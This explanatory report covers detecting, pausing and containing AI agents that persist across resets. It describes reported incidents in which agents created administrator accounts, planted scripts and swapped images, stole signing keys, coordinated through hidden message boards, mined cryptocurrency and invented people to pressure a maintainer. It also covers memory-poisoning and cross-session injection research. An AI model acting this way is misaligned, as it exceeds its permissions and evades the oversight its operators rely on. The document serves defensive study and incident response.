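Shared services can hold programs as well as notes. The plug-ins that OpenAI's agents installed in Artifactory fit ATT&CK's idea of persistence well, since they let agents keep running commands inside the service. Caches are harder to check because their contents change constantly. OpenAI reports that on July 9 an agent got Artifactory to store an agent-controlled image (a ready-made copy of a system) under a trusted image's name. A later test that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version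 and run it automatically. OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any test had used the image.

Accounts and keys often work from anywhere until someone cancels them. ATT&CK lists both creating accounts and altering existing ones as persistence techniques. When OpenAI's responders began cleaning up on July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

ATT&CK also lists scheduled jobs, which are programs that a computer runs at set times. A scheduled job can act when no agent is running, and might recreate a file that the team has deleted. OpenAI's agents used background scripts in a similar way. On Hugging Face's servers, they ran one that checked for new commands every five seconds. Wijk and colleagues describe other agents that left scripts in their own test environments. These scripts waited for the automatic scorer to start after the agent had finished,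 then posted information about the scorer to the message board. The researchers counted 351 such messages, although agents set off some of the scripts by accident.

Outside websites may be the hardest place to clear, because a company can't restore somebody else's server. Besides the account at Organization 1, OpenAI's agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face to pass commands to the servers they controlled. ATT&CK lists most outside storage under purposes other than persistence, so a team that checked only ATT&CK's persistence entries could miss it.

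Finally, training can carry a habit from one run into later ones through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to make a post on a test social media site show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. ATT&CK's persistence techniques include no obvious equivalent. Habits can persist this way only when an organisation trains on its agents' runs, since ordinary use of a finished model doesn't change its weights.

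### The key that earlier agents left behind

On July 19, six days after the theft of Artifactory's signing key, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found the key in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had also left what was needed to unlock and use it. The new agents made themselves administrators, and from there reached OpenAI's cloud systems and obtained access tokens for its store of secrets.

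The second model came from the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI planned to release next, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI points out that these agents did not need to keep a hidden program running inside Artifactory, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. Searching for hidden programs would therefore not have been enough to shut them out.

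Whatever an intruding agent stored outside its own machine remains after the agent is deleted, and can give the same powers to an agent that had no part in the original break-in. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that Eric Wallace of OpenAI made a similar point at the Black Hat security conference: a model that finds unauthorised access can "leave the door open for other agents".

The weakness was in the ordinary reset between runs, which gave each agent a fresh sandbox but left the shared cache unchanged. The July 6 rebuild of Artifactory was not at fault, because the theft came a week later. Nobody at OpenAI had yet realised that there was a key to replace.

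### Four checks, in order

The team should first compare the environment with its clean image, a saved copy from before any agent used it, because this is the most exact check. Software computes a fingerprint of every file in both and lists whatever is new, missing or different. The comparison should also cover settings, scheduled jobs and running programs, and the team needs a similar dated record for each shared service. The team should keep the clean image where no agent can write and identify it by its fingerprint, since the image swap of July 9 would have fooled anyone who relied on the name.

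Next, the team compares accounts and keys with the approved list. As with the credential ledger, it should rely on the services' own records, and it should also check whether approved accounts have gained new permissions. This comparison works badly for signing keys, because an agent may have obtained a key that is on the approved list. For those keys, the team has to check whether any run could have read them.

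Suppose the company resets the billing environment after run 214. It compares the environment, the shared server and its cloud account with records from the day before, and finds 17 differences. Twelve are software packages in the cache, with fingerprints that match the publisher's, and one is a note about the billing fault in the agent's memory folder. The company had declared both kinds in advance. That leaves 17 − 12 − 1 = 4 leftovers:

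| Leftover | Where the team found it | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary test report | Shared server | The testing tool leaves one after every run |
| Script | Shared server | Run 214 wrote it, and run 219 opened it during an unrelated task |
| Nightly job that starts the script | Shared server | Run 214 created it, though the task involved no scheduling |
| Cloud storage key | Cloud account | Run 214 created it, and nobody has used it since |

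The test report is probably harmless, and the company can declare it or fix the tool. The script and the nightly job need attention together, because removing only the job would leave a script that any agent could start by hand. The unused key is a concern because it still works. All four leftovers are outside the virtual machine, so comparing only the machine with its image would have missed them.

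The third check is to trace what one run wrote and another run read, as with the script and run 219. Most such pairs on a shared server are harmless, so the team looks for those that the declaration doesn't cover. It has to count names as well as contents, because an agent that only lists a folder may have read a message. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents put messages in folder names, in descriptive fields attached to stored items, and in requests for invented web pages whose names the cache then recorded.

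There can be too much data for anyone to read. The part of the cache that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders. The agents began their messages with the same two letters, so a search for those letters cut the number to about 1.2 million, most of which were fragments of larger files.

For the last check, the team starts a fresh agent in an isolated copy of the reset environment and records what the agent finds. The agent should get plenty of time and at least one task it cannot finish, because an easy task would probably make this a weak test. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had longer to work. The copy is isolated because any leftover the agent finds may still work. The discovery of the signing key on July 19 was in effect an accidental run of this test on live systems.

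A team can also test its reset procedure before anything goes wrong. In a trial run, an agent writes a harmless, unique phrase everywhere it can. The team then resets the environment and has a fresh agent look for the phrase. OpenAI says it is adding automated probers to its research systems to regularly test whether its controls work.

None of these checks would reveal a habit stored in the model's weights. A developer could look for one by giving the same impossible tasks, in a clean environment, to versions of the model from before and after a training run, and counting how often each version tries to get around its restrictions.

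### Detecting an attack spread over several sessions

Tracing one run's writes to another run's reads may not show the runs' combined effect. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, April 2026) presents a benchmark for attacks split across many sessions (separate conversations with an agent). In one example, users make requests over six sessions that could each pass for routine work. They ask an agent to list its data sources, describe some settings files, read the one for a database, summarise it, encode the summary and send the result to an outside address.

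The benchmark has 54 invented scenarios. Of these, 26 are attacks, each of a different type. Another 14 are ordinary work, and the remaining 14 are harmless work, such as a long series of approvals, that resembles an attack. Every scenario gives the agent a role with stated limits, so it is clear what would break the rules.

Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session separately. Another read the full log of users' messages in a single pass. The third read at most 50 messages, which a separate program had ranked as the most surprising.

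In a harder version of the test, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, reworded the attack sessions that the first detector had flagged. The model had up to six attempts at each session and had to keep details such as file names and web addresses. After the rewording, the first detector flagged no sessions in 12 of the 26 attacks.

| What the detector read | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms on ordinary work (of 14) | False alarms on attack-like work (of 14) |
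|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| A selection of 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

Reading the entire log did not help the second detector much, even though the longest log filled less than 15 per cent of the model's context window. Azarafrooz argues that the harmless messages obscured the signs of an attack. This suggests that a team tracing writes between runs should first pick out the suspicious writes instead of giving a model the entire log.

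Three of the attack types involve an agent's memory or the documents it retrieves. After the rewording, the detector with the selection caught all three, while the other detectors caught one each. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there was only one scenario of each type.

The whole benchmark is small, so the 19 out of 26 reworded attacks are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 54 to 86 per cent, and the full log's 13 with a rate from 32 to 68 per cent. Azarafrooz used only Anthropic's models and did not refine the first drafts of the prompts. Even the best detector raised false alarms on 3 of the 28 harmless scenarios, or 11 per cent, which would be far too many in daily use. The scores measure whether a detector recognised an attack, but not always whether it did so in time to prevent harm. Since the detectors read what users asked for, none of them would have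 noticed a signing key in a cache.

### Instructions planted in an agent's memory

An outsider can use an agent's memory to make a prompt injection last. Suppose a supplier's email says the customer wants copies of all outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the request as a preference may leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

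In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in five memory systems. They added one malicious instruction to something the agent read during its first task, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. Each task started with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieved. The main test used 93 series of 3 to 35 tasks each, and the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

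Four of the systems stored the instruction in some form at least 97 per cent of the time, and the fifth, Mem0, did so 61 per cent of the time. The agents then carried out the instruction in 8 to 21 per cent of later tasks, depending on the system. When the researchers had another model refine the wording for each memory system, the range rose to between 9 and 46 per cent. With the refined wording, the attack worked in at least one later task in 30 to 71 per cent of the series.

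The researchers compared snapshots of the memory from before and after the first task, much like comparing an environment with its clean image. This let them separate the original entry from copies the memory system made later, for instance when it saved an account of a task in which the agent had obeyed the instruction. In a system called A-MEM, 63 per cent of the later tasks that retrieved the refined instruction retrieved at least one copy. Deleting only the original entry would have left those copies in place.

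These results also show why testing a fresh agent can't replace a comparison. In one test run, the memory system Graphiti stored the malicious instruction word for word but left it out of what it retrieved. A fresh agent might have noticed nothing, but a later request could retrieve the instruction. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the agents obeyed the malicious instruction in at most 5 per cent of later tasks. With Memora, however, 45 per cent of the task series still had at least one successful attack. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a deliberately delayed attack called Trojan Hippo, which plants an instruction through a single tool call and activates it only in a later session.

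Popular products are also vulnerable. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about their users, which the models could still use after the malicious text was gone. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) attacked Claude Code and the open-source assistant OpenClaw, with average success rates between 56 and 82 per cent on its two measures.

Most defences try to keep bad entries out of memory. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* found that a defence written into the agent's prompt greatly reduced the number of bad entries but gave little protection against those already stored. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that filters that check entries as they are saved work much less well when the attack is subtler than a plainly corrupted entry. For example, an instruction may be harmful only in combination with another, or only after a certain event. *From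 Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that the features that make memory useful on long tasks, such as saving and retrieving a lot, also give attackers more opportunities. Filters are still worth having, but a team also needs to inspect what is already in memory.

### Telling leftovers apart

Items left after a reset can look similar whether they came from approved memory, a tool that failed to delete them, an outsider, or an agent that left them deliberately. To tell these apart, a team needs to know which run wrote the item, what that run had read beforehand, and who has used the item since.

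Approved memory should match the declaration in content as well as location. A company may want its billing agent to remember that a customer prefers to pay in euros. But if the same file contains an instruction to copy invoices to an outside address, the team should find out where that instruction came from.

Accidental residue usually has an ordinary technical explanation, like the test report that the company's tool leaves after every run. It isn't addressed to anyone, and other runs of the same task tend to produce it too. It can still cause trouble, and *PerMIT* cites research in which shared data affected other users without any attacker. OpenAI found a similar problem in training. Agents sometimes wrote notes into shared systems to remember something or to test how a system worked. Some agents that found these notes concluded that they were not alone and could use the same system to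 collaborate.

If an outsider planted the instruction, the log should show the agent reading it somewhere before saving it. Suppose the request about invoices appears in an email at 10:02 and in the agent's memory at 10:05, and the user never asked for anything similar. The email is probably the source, especially if other runs that read it saved the same request. The wording may not match because memory systems often summarise what they store, so Yang and colleagues counted reworded and partial versions of their instruction as well as exact ones. The log also has to include the text of the email, or the team may have nothing to compare the memory entry with.

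Notes that an agent leaves on purpose are often more useful to a later run than to the one that wrote them. During the OpenAI incident, one agent passed a file of its findings to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. Others saved copies of their notes on the message board because their environments sometimes restarted without warning and lost recent work. If the operator has kept the agent's reasoning, it may show whether the agent left something behind on purpose. For example, an agent that left a script to report on the scorer wrote that the script would benefit its peers but not itself.

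Such notes are often legitimate, but one is more worrying if it contains credentials or if the agent put it where people were unlikely to look. A note may also outlast its author's need for it. Wijk and colleagues report that after July 13, a later group of agents found OpenAI's message board and copied the first group's method of signing messages to prove who had written them.

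## Deciding whether to stop an agent

The cloud storage key that run 214 left behind might be a careless mistake or the start of a theft. Whoever finds it has to decide whether to stop the billing agents before knowing which it is. The mildest option is a pause, which lets the run resume later. A team could pause an agent at every sign of accumulation or persistence, or dismiss such signs as edge cases until it has proof. Either policy can be a serious mistake, depending on how many alarms are false and how much damage the agent could do.

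### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company has 100,000 agent runs, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so under 1 per cent of its alarms are true. These figures are illustrative, but false-alarm rates can be higher than 1 per cent. ELICIT, which looked for employees reading documents they did not need, flagged 1.5 per cent of the other employees each day.

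In *The Base-Rate Fallacy*, Axelsson (2000) explained the problem with a medical example. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99 per cent of the time, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because the 1 per cent of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. Axelsson noted that this surprises most people, himself included, because they overlook how rare the disease is.

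The general formula for the chance that an alarm is true is

P = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate (the share of runs that are harmful), d is the share of harmful runs that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. Catching all 10 harmful runs would hardly help, because the 1,000 false alarms would remain and only 1 per cent of alarms would be true. Reducing f to 0.1 per cent instead would raise that share to 8 per cent. Axelsson therefore concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in intrusion detection, and warned that the rate a team needs may be too low to achieve.

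### When two signs appear together

Requiring a second sign can help more than improving the detector. Suppose the company detects each sign as well as before but raises an alarm only when a run shows both accumulation and persistence. If the signs are independent, both appear in 81 per cent of harmful runs and 0.01 per cent of harmless ones. The company then gets about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 45 per cent of its alarms are true.

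Independence here means that a harmless run with one sign is no more likely than other harmless runs to have the other sign. In practice, the signs often have a common cause. A tool that caches settings files might copy credentials the task didn't need and leave them on a shared server, which would set off both detectors without any misuse. If half of the 1,000 harmless runs with one sign also had the other, the company would get 500 false alarms instead of 10, and under 2 per cent of its alarms would be true. Each detector misses one harmful run in ten, so both will flag 8 or 9 of the 10 harmful runs whether or not the signs are independent.

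A team can measure the overlap in runs that people have reviewed and found harmless. If each sign appears in 1 per cent of 100,000 such runs, both would appear together in about 10 by chance. If they appear together in 200, the signs are correlated, and the second adds much less evidence than the formula would indicate.

Two warning signs are least useful together when they come from the same event, such as when one rule reacts to an agent saving a payroll password and another reacts to the file containing it. Signs recorded by different systems are more useful because one innocent tool is less likely to cause both. For example, the payroll system might record a login with a password the agent was never given, while a comparison with the clean image reveals a new script on the shared server.

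### What a needless pause costs

An alarm that is probably false may still justify a pause, because a missed theft can cost far more than a short interruption. Let P be the chance that the run is harmful, C the cost of a needless pause, and L the loss that a pause would avert. Pausing wastes C if the run is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of P × L. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

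P > C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless pause costs $200 in staff time and delay. If a pause could avert a loss of $1 million, the threshold is 200 / 1,000,200, or 0.02 per cent. For a loss of $10,000 it is about 2 per cent. One sign from the company's detector means a 0.9 per cent chance of harm, which justifies a pause when $1 million is at stake but not when $10,000 is. The table applies the rule to different evidence, again with illustrative figures:

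| Evidence | Chance of harm | Pause to avert a $10,000 loss? | Pause to avert a $1 million loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.001% | No | No |
| One sign | 0.9% | No | Yes |
| Two signs, where half of harmless runs with one also have the other | 1.6% | No | Yes |
| Two signs, where a tenth of harmless runs with one also have the other | 7.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Two independent signs | 45% | Yes | Yes |

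The totals across all runs give the same answer. Pausing the agent after every alarm based on a single sign would cause about 1,000 needless pauses, costing $200,000. It would also prevent nine losses, saving $9 million if each loss were $1 million but only $90,000 if each were $10,000.

L is the hardest number to estimate. It includes only the damage that a pause can still prevent, so it may be small if the agent has already sent the data to a public website. But the team can usually look up what a credential opens and who can reach something the agent left behind. If there is one warning sign and a pause costs $200, the team only needs to decide whether L is more than about $22,000.

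Hoarded data or credentials and persistence across resets call for immediate containment only in some cases. One is when an agent has used an administrator's key that nobody issued to it, because the possible loss is large and a pause does little harm. Immediate containment isn't needed when an agent has read a stray password to an empty database, or when a testing tool has left a report behind.

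When the possible loss is very large, the rule stops helping the company decide which alarms to act on. At a loss of about $20 million, the threshold falls to 0.001 per cent, which is the chance of harm in a run that set off no alarm, so the rule would require pausing every run. Since the company can't do that, it has to reduce what its agents can access.

A team can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly, while ignoring signals makes a detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. How long to wait depends on how fast the loss grows. If a $1 million loss would build up evenly over ten hours, waiting half an hour would put $50,000 at risk. With a 0.9 per cent chance of harm, that wait would cost about $450 on average, which is more than the pause would cost. If the total loss were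 $10,000, the same wait would cost about $4.50, so the team could look for a second sign while the agent kept working.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule that makes stopping the default after a severe alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the system raises such an alarm. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power. These investigators examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

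The word "conclusively" sets a high standard, but the cost rule supports it when a lot is at stake. If a $200 pause could avert a $1 million loss, the team should let the agent continue only when at least 99.98 per cent sure that the run is harmless. The default also matters when responders are unsure, as they may have been on June 27, when they advised that the ExploitGym run could continue.

OpenAI requires this monitoring when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success). For Astra, which may have critical hacking abilities, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI pays for this even if no alarm goes off, so the expense is not part of C.

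The new rule might not have stopped the June run. The alert that day came from a network monitoring tool, but OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning and actions. A port sweep during a hacking test also might not have counted as a severe violation.

OpenAI's planned severity triggers should help with this. Its technical report describes a framework that will cover both model behaviour and security signals and define a response for each level of severity. The report's examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting past another company's security controls. For training runs, OpenAI also plans separate thresholds for containing a problem immediately, fixing it during training, and fixing it before the next run.

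The example of coordination between runs would cover the message board and some other forms of persistence. None of the examples covers hoarding credentials, so an agent that had collected ten passwords and tested them might not trigger a response until it used one to cross a boundary. OpenAI was still developing the framework when it published the report, and may add credential hoarding later.

The response time is a weakness because a fast agent could issue hundreds of commands before the deadline for responding. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, and responders then have another 30 minutes. They can end an experiment sooner, and OpenAI is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the alert. But in the ten-hour example, it would be better to pause the agent first and then investigate. OpenAI says its eventual goal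 is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

### Edge case or pattern

OpenAI's technical report describes the July incident as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events were the impossible tasks, the models' perseverance over long periods, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day, calls the incident a "warning shot". Both descriptions could be true, but a responder who thinks of such behaviour as an outlier will probably be slower to stop the next agent.

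None of the conditions was especially rare on its own. ExploitGym included many tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and the main model had learned in training to persevere and to improvise ways to communicate. A developer that gives very hard tasks to models like these should expect the same conditions to combine again.

Something similar happened within two weeks at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into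 a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI also found persistence between runs. One agent posted public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them. As in the OpenAI incident, some agents had reason to think their task was impossible, because AISI had misconfigured their instructions. But agents also went outside their permitted bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

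Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent. At that base rate, an alarm from the illustrative detector would have an 89 per cent chance of being true, instead of under 1 per cent. Much of the disagreement about edge cases is therefore about base rates, so a responder can't settle it by examining one alarm more closely.

The 8 per cent is a poor guide to other settings, though, and AISI warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some agents built on what others had left, so the runs were not independent. The rate also varied greatly between models. Agents went out of bounds in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. A team with enough runs should estimate the base rate separately for each model it uses.

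Wijk and colleagues mention "tens of thousands" of agents in the July incident, which allows another rough estimate. If there were at least 20,000, at most 6 per cent used the main message board and at most 3.5 per cent joined the attack. These agents influenced one another, so the rate might have been much lower if the first few had never found a place to write.

In the AISI case, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then, the agents had been acting out of bounds for three days, since July 25. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

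Alibaba researchers training an agent model called ROME also learned of a problem from a security tool. According to their training report, the company's firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and traced the traffic to the agent. The agent had no instructions to do any of this. A team that expects only human attackers may lose time in the same way.

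METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 public cases happened in real use, which makes it harder to dismiss the problem as a side effect of testing.

The catalogue can't provide a base rate, because nobody knows how many runs it was drawn from. METR included only the most interesting cases from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* concludes from the 44 cases that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off. That conclusion is fair, but it gives little indication of how often such cases occur. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically, which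 would help establish a base rate if they also counted the harmless runs.

METR adds that routine monitoring could have caught all 44, since no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its records. But an agent that had erased its records would be less likely to appear in the catalogue.

OpenAI's published cases show how long such behaviour can go unnoticed. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports the first cases that the company released under a new disclosure framework in September. By mid-October it had published 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The latest four all happened in June, but OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. A low count of known incidents in June would therefore have been weak evidence that such behaviour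 was rare.

At least two of those four cases involved accumulation. One agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and used the wallet to pay for something its task required. A credential ledger would probably have shown the wallet as an excess credential on June 26, the day the agent used it, but OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

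The behaviour also affected more organisations than OpenAI had first described. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents looking for FBI crime data had requested one page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times. Those requests put the agents' queries and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read.

Most of this evidence comes from tests with weakened safeguards, and the rate in ordinary products is probably much lower. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. If a hundredfold reduction applied to AISI's 8 per cent, the base rate would be about 0.08 per cent, and about 7 per cent of the illustrative detector's alarms would be true. One alarm would still justify a $200 pause to avert a $10,000 loss. A billing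 agent with a narrow job may be safer still, perhaps closer to the 1 in 10,000 of the original example, in which case one alarm would justify the pause only if the potential loss were larger.

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST) places the recent incidents at Level 2, the middle of a five-level scale of warnings about loss of control (Level 0 is normal conditions). The paper lists unauthorised acquisition of resources among the behaviours to watch for, which supports treating accumulation as a warning sign even if an agent has not yet caused harm.

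### The case against pausing early

Alarm fatigue is the most serious practical objection. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides, warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable a detector or ignore it. At half an hour each, the 1,000 false alarms in the example would take responders 500 hours. That would occupy about three full-time people if the 100,000 runs were spread over a month, but more than 60 if they all took place in a day. Tired responders might also dismiss half of the true alarms, in which case a detector that catches 90 per cent of harmful runs would lead to only 45 per cent being stopped.

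This objection is a good reason to limit the number of alarms, but not to ignore those that involve large losses. A team can rank alarms by expected loss (P × L), so that a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million comes before a 10 per cent chance of losing $10,000. For low-value systems, the team can wait for a second warning sign before calling anyone.

Pausing an agent also disrupts its work. An agent that sorts invoices may lose only a few minutes, but stopping one halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable. C is then much higher than $200, and it may be better to let the agent reach a safe point first. But when the possible loss is large, C has to be very high to change the decision. With one warning sign and $1 million at stake, pausing is worthwhile as long as a needless pause would cost less than about $9,000.

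Acting late can interrupt far more work. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". Some of the security work was probably necessary anyway, because Astra's abilities also worried the company, so not all of the cost and delay can be attributed to the decision to let the June run continue.

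The last objection is that staff may stop taking pauses seriously even when they follow the procedure. If 99 out of 100 pauses end with someone pressing "resume", people will start pressing it without reading the evidence. Researchers with a deadline may ask for exemptions or move their work to a system that nobody monitors. They have some room to do this if the rule is only that staff are "expected" to pause.

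Someone outside the project should decide whether to stop the agent. If that person judges the alarm false, they should write down why before the agent resumes. Managers can also plant test runs in which an agent uses a credential it was not given, to see how often responders miss them. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to the X-rays that baggage screeners see. The tests also let responders see realistic misuse more often than once in a hundred alarms.

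### Responses short of a full stop

Many of these objections are weaker if a team has options between doing nothing and stopping everything. It can record an event, revoke a credential, require a person to approve the agent's next actions, pause the run, or pause every run that shares the same model or service. OpenAI is building monitoring with tiered responses of this kind.

The cost rule applies to each response separately. Suppose cancelling an excess password costs $5 and would prevent half of a $10,000 loss. The threshold is 5 / 5,005, or about 0.1 per cent, so one sign that indicates a 0.9 per cent chance of harm justifies cancelling the password but not a $200 pause. The team should watch what the agent does next, because it may look for another way in. If it tries a second password, the team has new evidence and can pause it.

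A limited response is a poor choice when the agent has already shared what it found. Cancelling one password does little if other agents have copied others from a message board, and pausing one agent leaves the rest running. The team then has to stop everything that could have read the board, which disrupts more work but also prevents more harm.

An operator can stop an agent without accusing it or its user of anything. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a monitor that can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem. According to the guide, a flag means only that someone needs to review the agent's actions, and the monitor may flag legitimate work. Treating flags this way makes it easier to stop an agent on weak evidence, provided someone does the review promptly.

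Pausing an agent can also allow its work to resume more safely. OpenAI describes an earlier internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While a limited group was using the model under monitoring, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access, still under monitoring.

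The four leftovers from the billing agents' reset call for different responses. The team can record the test report and leave it alone. It should cancel the cloud storage key at once, because nobody is using it and cancelling it would do little harm. Because of the script and its nightly job, the team should pause any agent that can reach the shared server until it knows what the script does. Run 219 opened the script during an unrelated task, and other agents may do the same.

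## Containing an agent

Suppose a billing agent logs in to the payroll system with a password that nobody gave it, and the security team stops the run. The agent may already have started other programs, copied passwords to a shared server or left instructions for later agents, and stopping the run doesn't undo any of this.

### The steps in order

The team pauses the run first, because this takes seconds and prevents the agent from doing anything new. The software that runs the agent stops passing the model's commands to its tools. The team also freezes the whole virtual machine, because programs the agent has started can keep running after the agent is paused, like the script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds.

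Next, the team cuts the machine's network access in both directions. This keeps the agent's programs from reconnecting if an investigator later needs to restart the frozen machine. The team should make the change at a firewall outside the machine, since an agent with administrator rights could reverse a setting inside it. OpenAI is adding controls to prevent research workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

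The team then copies the machine's memory and disk, the agent's context and the logs to a store that no agent can reach. It copies the memory first because memory is lost if the machine shuts down, and it may hold the only readable copy of a script or a decrypted key. A fingerprint of each copy lets investigators show later that nobody has altered it. The copies probably contain working passwords, so few people should have access to them.

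After that, the team revokes every credential the agent held or could have created. The credential ledger lists the ones it received, read, tested or used. The team checks the agent's permissions to find the ones it could have created. If the agent could create cloud storage keys, every key created in that account since the run began is suspect until someone explains it. The team should start with credentials that can create others, because another agent with a copy of one could replace each key as the team cancels it. Changing a password may not end open sessions, so the team has to close those too.

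The fifth step is to pause related runs, which may have the same credentials or instructions. Finally, the team searches shared services for anything the agent left, using the same checks as after a reset, and copies each item before removing it.

This order works when the problem seems limited to one run. If agents are already sharing what they find, the team should pause the first run and the related runs at the same time. Otherwise, the other agents could use the stolen credentials while the team is still copying a disk.

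### Preserving evidence and cutting access

Copying a large disk might take 20 minutes, and an agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue 120 in that time. Freezing the machine before copying it stops the agent from acting and keeps the evidence as it was. The team can't freeze a shared service without interrupting everyone who uses it, but they might block changes for a few minutes while they take a copy. If an agent is using a stolen credential to read customer data, the team should revoke it immediately, even if they lose some evidence.

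NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) describes a riskier way to gather evidence, in which some organisations move an intruder into a sandbox and watch what happens next. NIST warns that delaying containment can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or reach other systems, and it advises responders to consult their legal department first. Operators have less reason to take this risk with an agent, because they can save the machine and the agent's context, then continue the run later in an isolated copy.

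Evidence preserved during containment can later identify an attacker. OpenAI's responders preserved the files in the Organization 1 account when they removed them from public view. Those files included the Hugging Face credentials that revealed who had attacked the company.

Evidence can also disappear before anyone stops the run. According to OpenAI's timeline for July 19, programs and storage that agents had created in its cloud systems were deleted at 17:11. Responders began stopping the runs 26 minutes later. OpenAI does not say whether agents or staff deleted them, or whether anyone had copied the programs and storage.

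### How many runs to pause

Pausing every run of a model may interrupt hundreds of harmless tasks, but pausing only one may leave the problem running elsewhere. The right group depends on how the problem could have spread:

| What the team found | Runs to pause |
|---|---|
| One run used a password it was not given, with no sign of sharing | That run |
| An agent exposed a credential that several runs share | Every run that holds the credential |
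| An agent left a script or message on a shared service | Every run that can read the service |
| An email contained planted instructions | Every run that read the email or a memory based on it |
| Runs with no contact misbehaved in the same way | Every run of that model on similar tasks |

Suppose a company has 300 runs in progress, of which 120 use the same model and 40 can reach the shared server. If an agent left a script on the server, pausing those 40 runs should be enough. Pausing all 120 makes sense if the cause seems to be the model. When the team can't tell, it should pause all 120 briefly and resume each run after finding nothing suspicious in its logs, because resuming a harmless run is easier than recovering stolen data.

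Responders need a way to find and stop these groups quickly. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task. Without such tools, staff might have to look for each run by hand while the agents keep running.

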